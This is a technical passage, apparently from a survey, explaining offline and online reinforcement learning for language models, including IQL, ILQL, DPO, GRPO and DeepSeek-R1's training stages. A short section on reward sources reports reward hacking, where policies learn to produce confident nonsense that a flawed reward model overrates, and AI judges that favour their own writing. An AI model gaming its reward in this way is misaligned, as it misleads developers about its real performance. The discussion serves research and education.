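$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

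where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$, this gives the ordinary average. At $\tau=0.9$, actions better than $V$ count nine times as much as actions worse than $V$. If half the workers with a calm customer guessed (worth 0) and half repaired (worth 10), $V$ is 5 at $\tau=0.5$, 9 at $\tau=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\tau=0.99$.

$\tau$ must be higher when good actions are rare. If only one worker in ten repaired, $V$ would be only 5 even at $\tau=0.9$. But a very high $\tau$ gives chance errors in the estimates more influence, and Rawat describes 0.7 as a balance between the two problems. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, and 0.9 for mazes that required combining routes.

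The second step averages over the outcomes that followed an action. Without this step, a high expectile would make a risky action look as good as its luckiest outcome, just as return conditioning does.

The third step is still a form of imitation, but it weights each recorded action by $e^{\eta(Q-V)}$, where the developer chooses $\eta$. With $\eta=0.5$, a repair worth 10 gets $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of a guess worth 0.

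Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL in a small maze, using data from one optimal route and 99 attempts made of random moves. A method that estimated the value of the average recorded behaviour gave values that fell quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL's estimates were close to the true values.

In six maze datasets, a simulated four-legged robot usually had to combine parts of different routes. IQL averaged 63 out of 100, CQL 51, the Decision Transformer 19 and plain imitation 17. On nine datasets of walking and running, many of which contained near-optimal attempts, IQL averaged 77 and CQL 78, while imitating only the best tenth of the attempts scored 74. Learning values therefore helped most when the record contained few good attempts but had good parts that could be combined.

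### When does it beat imitation?

In theory, offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over behavioural cloning when the data come from a perfect expert. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that both methods are then limited by the same lack of data about states the expert never visited.

They identify three conditions that favour reinforcement learning. The first is a change in where attempts start, and the second is that only a few states require an exact choice. For example, a robot can cross an open room in many directions but must steer precisely through a narrow doorway. A reinforcement learner can learn from rewards that many directions are good enough, while an imitator is trained to copy the exact mixture of directions in the record.

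The third condition is noisy data. Recordings of a skilled but error-prone worker show what happens after mistakes, so they can cover states that perfect recordings leave out. Kumar, Hong and colleagues tested this with equal amounts of data on three simulated robot tasks that involve drawers and objects. Their success rates were:

| Task | Imitation of expert | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
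|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The first three columns of results use the same expert data, and CQL clearly beat imitation there only after tuning, which adjusted the network to prevent overfitting or underfitting and needed no new attempts. CQL's advantage over imitation was much larger on noisy data. On recordings of people controlling a simulated robotic hand, however, tuned CQL and imitation did about equally well. These experiments are from 2022 and used small networks trained for one kind of task, so they are better evidence about which conditions matter than about how large the gain would be for a language model.

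### Value functions for language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, which gives a value function many untried actions to overrate. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL to this setting. Their method, ILQL, trains one model to imitate the record and another to estimate $Q$ and $V$ for each token. When the system writes, it combines the two:

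$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{\eta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $\pi_0$ is the imitating model. With $\eta=1$, an advantage of 2 multiplies a token's odds relative to an average token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The imitating model gives some probability even to bizarre tokens, whose estimated values are unreliable, so ILQL also includes a small CQL penalty.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL with GPT-2 small on a game in which the model asks questions to identify a picture. It loses a point for each turn until the picture can be identified from the conversation. The recorded conversations were already close to optimal for this reward, and ILQL scored −5.21 while ordinary fine-tuning scored −5.25. Snell and colleagues then added a two-point penalty whenever the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". ILQL now scored −5.57, fine-tuning on the best conversations scored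 −7.48, and fine-tuning on all of them scored −10.85. So the value function helped when the goal differed from that of the recorded speakers.

Failures were also useful in training a model to write Reddit comments. An automatic toxicity filter deducted 5 points for a moderately toxic comment and 10 for a toxic one. A model trained with ILQL on both toxic and non-toxic comments received no penalties, while a model that imitated only non-toxic comments averaged a penalty of 0.74 points.

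Later tests were less favourable. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, report that offline reinforcement learning had not reliably beaten supervised fine-tuning on dialogue tasks. One reason they suggest is that the targets in the Bellman update shift as the estimates change, which makes training unstable in large networks. Another is that methods such as ILQL add a new output for values, which starts from random weights and can't use the token probabilities the model has already learned.

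Q-SFT stores values in the token probabilities themselves. It scales rewards so that returns lie between 0 and 1, then trains on each recorded action with an imitation loss weighted by

$$w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_0(a'\mid s')}$$

where $p$ is the probability that this training produces. The remaining weight, $1-w$, is spread evenly over all the other tokens. With a large vocabulary, each recorded action ends up with a probability of roughly its frequency times its value. Filtering on the flight page would get $0.3\times0.9=0.27$, and dividing by the frequency of 0.3 gives back the value of 0.9.

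Hong and colleagues prove that $p$ never exceeds the true value for actions whose value isn't negligible. But the final policy multiplies the imitator's probabilities by $e^{\eta p}$ without dividing $p$ by the frequency. For taking the top flight, $p=0.7\times0.6=0.42$, so on these numbers the policy would move towards the common but worse choice. The caution that guards against untried actions can therefore also make the policy less likely to choose good actions that are rare.

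The method still did well in tests on small models. In a game of Twenty Questions, where the player loses a point for every question that isn't a correct guess, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and fine-tuning −17.3. Q-SFT beat fine-tuning on all six types of task in a simulated home, while ILQL did worse than fine-tuning on four. On a shopping website, Q-SFT scored 0.63 out of 1 and fine-tuning 0.55.

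### Learning from comparisons

Many records contain no numerical rewards, only people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Developers can train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. But *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poor reward model can badly affect the result. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

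DPO starts from the usual objective of raising reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, generally the model before this training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective discourages departures from the reference model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

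$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The standard model of preferences says that the chance of choosing $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. DPO then makes the recorded choices as likely as possible by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

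Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. With $\beta=0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves the probability of the other, the loss falls to about 0.63.

DPO's loss would be just as low if the preferred response became half as likely and the rejected one fell to an eighth of its original probability. The lost probability would then go to responses outside the comparison, which perhaps nobody has judged. This resembles the problem of untried actions, although DPO has no Bellman update to spread the error. DPO also cannot combine steps from different attempts as a value function does, because it compares whole responses.

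*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and found that, with almost no tuning, it matched or beat existing reinforcement learning methods, including those based on PPO. The paper left open how well the resulting policy would generalise to unfamiliar prompts. Later comparisons with online training have tested whether a fixed set of preferences is enough.

### An offline method for mathematical reasoning

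A value function is also unnecessary if every attempt ends in an answer that a verifier can mark. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* to improve a mathematical model with 32 billion parameters. They had already fine-tuned it on 666,000 worked answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

They selected 6,068 difficult questions and had their model answer each one eight times. Another language model checked the answers against the known solutions. After discarding questions with all answers right or all wrong, and correct answers that were extremely long, they had 14,512 correct and 15,703 incorrect answers. Training on this fixed set minimised

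$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Unlike rejection sampling, this also makes the recorded mistakes less likely. Because the mean lies between 0 and 1, the gain from suppressing any one mistake is limited. If the loss used log-probabilities instead, training could keep lowering it forever by making a wrong answer ever less likely.

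The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 85.7% to 90.9%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 84.2% to 85.6%, a gain of less than half a problem. The average answer grew from about 22,500 tokens to 30,600 on AIME 2024 and from 26,000 to 39,800 on AIME 2025. Most of the improvement was on answers of more than 32,000 tokens.

Lu and colleagues prefer the offline method mainly for practical reasons. Generating answers is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning, and it goes faster when the machines don't have to wait for new weights after every update. Developers can also reuse the same answers to test different training settings. A fixed dataset also removes the feedback between generation and training that can make an online run collapse.

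They accept that the quality of the recorded answers limits what the method can achieve, and that the model can't discover increasingly complex reasoning as it improves. They therefore recommend the method for models that are already strong. Their results show that one fixed batch can improve such a model, but they didn't run an online method from the same starting point, so we can't tell which is better. They also didn't report a version trained only on the correct answers, which would have shown how much the incorrect ones contributed.

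## How does reinforcement learning from fresh attempts change a language model?

Online reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average, and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. But with the usual methods, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score, so the results depend heavily on what the model can already do.

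### The policy gradient

For a prompt $x$, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all possible responses $y$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights $\theta$, and calculus gives $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The direction that raises expected reward fastest is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

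The right side is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling a few and scoring them. They don't need the derivative of the reward, so the score can come from a program that only reports "right" or "wrong". They don't need a model of the airline's website either. The probability of a whole booking is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's choices and the website's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the website's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$.

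We can also subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, as long as it doesn't depend on the response. This leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=0$. If $b$ is the average reward for the prompt, $r-b$ estimates the advantage. Subtracting this baseline makes the updates less noisy. It also means that they lower the probability of failed attempts, which would otherwise contribute nothing.

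The gradient of supervised fine-tuning is $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. It also raises the log-probability of text, but it differs in three ways:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the response? | Usually a person or another model | The model in training |
| How much does it count? | Always 1 | $r-b$ |
| Can training push it down? | Only indirectly, by raising others | Yes, if it scores below the baseline |

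*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) accordingly describes fine-tuning as off-policy learning with a constant advantage of 1. The difference is easy to see on the flight results page. Let one parameter $z$ set the probability of filtering, $q=\sigma(z)$, and suppose that the model already matches the record, with $q=0.3$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-q=0.7$ for filtering and $-q=-0.3$ for taking the top flight. The two gradients are then

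$$\text{imitation: } 0.3(0.7)+0.7(-0.3)=0$$

$$\text{reward: } 0.3(0.9)(0.7)+0.7(0.6)(-0.3)=0.063$$

Imitation has nothing left to change, while reinforcement learning still moves the model towards filtering.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites fine-tuning as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for reproducing the expert's response and 0 otherwise, with an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. If the model gives that response a probability of 0.001, fine-tuning pushes towards it a thousand times as hard as the unweighted policy gradient would on average. The paper attributes unstable training and poor generalisation to this weight, but the weight also lets fine-tuning teach a response that the model would almost never write itself.

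*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives demonstrations less weight on questions the model can already answer. It subtracts the model's current success rate from the constant advantage of 1, so a demonstration has a weight of only 0.1 if the model already succeeds 90% of the time.

### One update with eight attempts

To use a baseline, developers have to estimate the average reward. PPO usually does this with a separate value model, about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) instead makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the advantage of attempt $i$ as

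$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the flight assistant makes eight attempts at one booking, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. With only one success, the figures would be +2.65 and −0.38, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

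All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so training penalizes even the steps that went well in a failed booking. This partly averages out over many groups, because those steps occur more often in successes, but it becomes a serious problem in long tasks.

For developers who reuse a batch for several training steps, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ between an attempt's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. It maximises

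$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, there is no further gain from a success once it is 20% more likely than before, or from a failure once it is 20% less likely. For the first reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which is a very loose limit. It reports that low values cut off the update for many tokens and made the model worse, while high values could make training unstable.

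GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. In a maths test described in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning. According to the supplement, long reasoning also makes a value model's predictions difficult, because it must predict the final score from a partial answer that the policy may later revise.

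### Why the starting model and the tasks matter

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so they don't change the model.

For a task with success rate $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$:

| Success rate | Groups that teach something |
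|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, the model makes about 1,000 attempts for each useful group. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 raises the share of useful groups to 1.6% but also doubles the number of attempts per group. If the model starts at a 10% success rate, more than half of its groups are useful. Fine-tuning first is therefore worthwhile even if it leaves the model wrong most of the time.

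The base model's pretraining text matters for the same reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. It also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add these deliberately.

A comparison of two smaller models, each with 32 billion parameters, also shows that reinforcement learning is limited when a model starts with little ability. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the one DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the one trained to imitate answers from the stronger R1 scored 72.6%. Imitation worked better for a small model here, but it required a stronger model to have been trained first.

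Developers can also adjust the tasks. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses a program that generates problems at different levels of difficulty. It concentrates training on the levels at the edge of what the model can solve, gives less weight to levels the model solves consistently, and introduces harder ones as the model improves. *Distill Where You Fail* instead uses guidance from a teacher model to recover a learning signal from failed groups of attempts.

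### The penalty for moving away

Reward alone gives a model no reason to keep writing varied or natural text. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy is to write it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, here written $\pi_0$:

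$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The optimum is the distribution that DPO also starts from, $\pi^*=\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows why. If we solve this formula for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, we get

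$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

If each action's reward on the flight page is its success rate, training with the penalty multiplies the odds of filtering by $e^{(0.9-0.6)/\beta}$. The assistant would filter 37% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 90% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, compared with 30% in the record.

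The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Here the reference model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the probability of the evidence. As in Bayes' rule, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Responses with equal rewards also keep their relative proportions, so at the optimum a model that could produce two correct proofs could still produce both.

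But a reward is not an observation. The developer can make the same reward count as weak evidence or as near proof by choosing $\beta$. The formula also describes an optimum that real training may never reach.

The likeness to Bayesian updating weakens further when developers replace the reference model during training. If training reached the optimum in each of $k$ periods and each result became the next reference, the final policy would be proportional to $\pi_0e^{kr/\beta}$. A Bayesian who did this would be counting the same evidence $k$ times. Replacing the reference can still be useful for increasing reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a close variant of the method behind the Kimi K2 model gets within any chosen distance of the best achievable reward with high probability.

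Korbak and colleagues argue that this kind of training succeeds because it keeps the model close to a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. This is plausible for chat, where variety and fluency matter and the reward is a rough proxy, but less so for mathematics, where DeepSeek got large gains with only a small penalty for diverging from a reference model that was itself updated during training. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, during training on human feedback, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point.

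An explicit penalty may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point often works about as well. In the evidence it cites, models trained with the penalty got higher scores from the reward model at a given distance, but their true reward was no higher.

Variety can also disappear by chance. If a model can produce two equally good proofs, a small batch may happen to contain more of one. Training on that batch can make that proof more likely, and the next batch is sampled from the updated model. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, such sampling noise reduces the expected variety of responses even when every response gets the same reward. They propose a penalty that applies only to changes in the mix of correct responses, which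 leaves training freer to reduce wrong ones.

### Where the reward comes from

For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, developers usually use a reward model trained on people's preferences. These people often disagree with each other. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time.

Fresh attempts correct a policy's mistaken estimates of its reward, but they don't correct mistakes in the reward model. If that model scores confident nonsense too highly, a policy that produces some will receive a high reward and produce more. DeepSeek saw this problem, called reward hacking, become more likely as training continued. In the last reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

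The preferences can also come from AI models. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had compared. AI judges are cheaper than people, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that such judges tend to favour their own writing and can be swayed by the order of the responses. To counter the effect of order, DeepSeek averaged four judgements of each pair, with the responses placed in random order.

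A verifier avoids most of this when the task has a checkable answer. A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests, and an impressive style doesn't affect the result. However, such a verifier gives no credit for a good solution with a slip in the last line, and full credit for a lucky guess. Pan and colleagues also list loss of diversity as a problem with training on such rewards.

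When the reward comes from the environment, the score depends on what the model's actions have changed. For the flight assistant, the training program can check whether the airline's database now contains the right booking. That check is a verifier, but the model also has to respond to whatever the website shows along the way. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes such training in real and synthetic environments. The environment can also be a conversation. Cook and colleagues also trained their model online, with a reward of 1 for each dialogue that reached a valid solution within the allowed number of turns.

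Environments are slow and expensive to run. Because each evaluation took a long time, DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1, and the model improved little over its predecessor on those tasks. By 2026 the company had a platform that could manage hundreds of thousands of isolated practice computers at once, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known public demonstration of these methods is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

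DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own markers. The training questions covered mathematics, programming and logic. Simple rules determined two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models because of the risk of reward hacking.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ was only 0.001, and the latest version of the model became the new reference every 400 steps.

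During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. (Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0%, the figure in the paper's first version, instead of 77.9%.) The model's responses also grew much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

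Part of the improvement depended on letting the model write longer responses. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The overall result shows that a base model can improve greatly from a checkable reward without fine-tuning on human demonstrations of reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities or used existing ones more reliably.

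R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning, which its reward did nothing to discourage. To make the more usable R1, DeepSeek alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for each stage, including IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its responses with another model's:

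| Model and its latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1: fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3: fine-tuning on about 800,000 varied examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1: reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

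Each stage of training mostly improved what its examples or rewards covered. After training on a few thousand examples, the model was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then closed most of the gap in mathematics and barely changed instruction-following. The large rise on AlpacaEval came in the final stage, when the rewards included preferences.

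During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. This slightly reduced its performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

### What open models use in 2026

GRPO and its relatives are now common, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents. Many alternatives keep the basic policy gradient but change how they limit or compare updates. *APPO* (2026) lists several, including CISPO, which limits the weights given to older samples instead of clipping the update, and GiGPO, which adds a second level of grouping for long tasks. Kimi K2 also used the group's average reward as its baseline. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on its open successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, again gives reinforcement learning a prominent place after pretraining.

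DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 in areas such as mathematics and programming. It used rules or test cases to score responses to tasks that were easy to check. For other tasks, the model itself scored responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trained it to do this scoring as well as to write responses.

Even a small departure from the model's real behaviour can bias this training. For example, DeepSeek's computers sometimes interrupt a response. Restarting these responses from scratch would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token and resumes where the model stopped.

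The company then combined more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. In the common version, each token that the student model writes gets the advantage

$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This advantage is positive when the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when it gives a lower one. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the advantage is $\log2\approx0.69$. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but it is trained to match a teacher, as in imitation. DeepSeek-V4's version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token rather than just the one the student wrote, which makes the updates less noisy.

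## Why do fresh attempts often beat a fixed dataset?

When a reward comes from running a program or checking an airline's database, a model can learn things from new attempts that its training data did not contain. But online training often beats training on a fixed dataset even when the reward comes from a reward model trained on that same dataset. The best-supported explanation is that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. Training on a model's own attempts also tends to do less damage to its other abilities, although a fixed dataset can do about as little damage if its answers are close to what the model would write.

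### Why the advantage is surprising

Suppose a developer has 10,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. The developer can train the model on them offline with DPO, or train a reward model on them and use it to score new summaries online. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that the online option seems to add nothing, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and no person has judged the new summaries.

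They prove that under idealised conditions both options lead to the same policy. The main condition is that rewards and policies are equally expressive, so that every candidate reward function has the form $r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for some policy $\pi$ that the language model can represent. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons. Offline training chooses $\hat\pi$, and the best reward model is $\log\hat\pi$. Online training with a bonus for variety then maximises

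$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The right side is never above zero, and it equals zero only when $\pi=\hat\pi$. All the sampling has led back to the policy that offline training had already found. A similar theorem shows that DPO matches online training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Both theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum.

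Swamy and colleagues show a related result for SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by training the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own. A simple version of SPIN has the same average update as supervised fine-tuning, because the model's own answers contribute only the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero. This is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged.

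### Testing the explanations on summaries

In practice, offline and online training give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarise posts using human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned network and learned from the same comparisons. Both versions used DPO with identical settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair.

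OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the summaries and preferred the online model's more often, although both models had trained for the same number of steps. The online model's lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training, with no new human judgements, also improved a model that had already finished offline training.

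Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the explanation that extra examples help by making the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. Offline methods may also be worse at keeping the model close to its reference. This probably contributes in some cases, but both versions here used the same penalty for moving away from the reference.

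Reward models might instead benefit more than policies from varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset from a single model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this data, online training from the fine-tuned model only matched offline training. But a round of online training still improved the offline-trained model, which this explanation doesn't predict.

Reward models also generalised better to unfamiliar summaries than the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy. However, they were already better at judging familiar summaries, even though the reward models and the policy started from the same network and used the same data, and this difference needs a separate explanation.

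The explanation that held up is that learning to check an answer is easier than learning to produce one. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A model can learn to check a route from just enough examples to show that a good route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it must learn the right direction at every point in the maze. A policy that writes text has a similar problem, because the probability it gives each token has to reflect everything that could follow, while a reward model scores the finished response.

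If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn a simple rule first. Online training then searches only for policies that do well under some simple rule, whereas offline training searches among all the policies the network can represent. The reward model and the policy can be networks of the same size, as long as the reward model has a simpler function to learn.

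This explanation predicts that the online advantage should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. The researchers first tested this with summaries only two words long, and online training improved the offline model's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the right order. To learn this score, a model would have to know each reference summary, which it could then copy. Online training gave no improvement, although more offline training helped slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

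A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. This evidence is good, but it covers only one task and one family of models. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, so the ROUGE-L result is more convincing. The theory predicts a larger advantage for online learning on tasks that need longer planning, but these experiments did not test that.

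### When the reward supplies new information

Fresh attempts can provide new information if the verifier tests them in the world. Suppose a model writes a new program and a computer runs it against a set of tests. No earlier record contained the result. If the model passes half the time, each result carries one bit of information. If it passes 1% of the time, each result carries only 0.08 bits on average, which is another reason to choose tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

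When the flight assistant first opens the fare calendar, the website's response is also new information. But if developers train a reward model on past test results and then stop running the tests, the original puzzle returns, because every new score depends only on old results.

### Forgetting

Studies of forgetting give the clearest separation of two ingredients of online reinforcement learning, on-policy data and reward.

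In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a yes-or-no reward and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge and programming, to find each method's best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The old abilities hardly changed as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but they declined substantially with fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

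To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own fresh answers** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| **Fixed answers from elsewhere** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

Both methods in the top row forgot less than those in the bottom row, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. The methods in the left column give every correct answer the same weight and wrong answers none, so their reward signal is effectively the same and only the source of their data differs.

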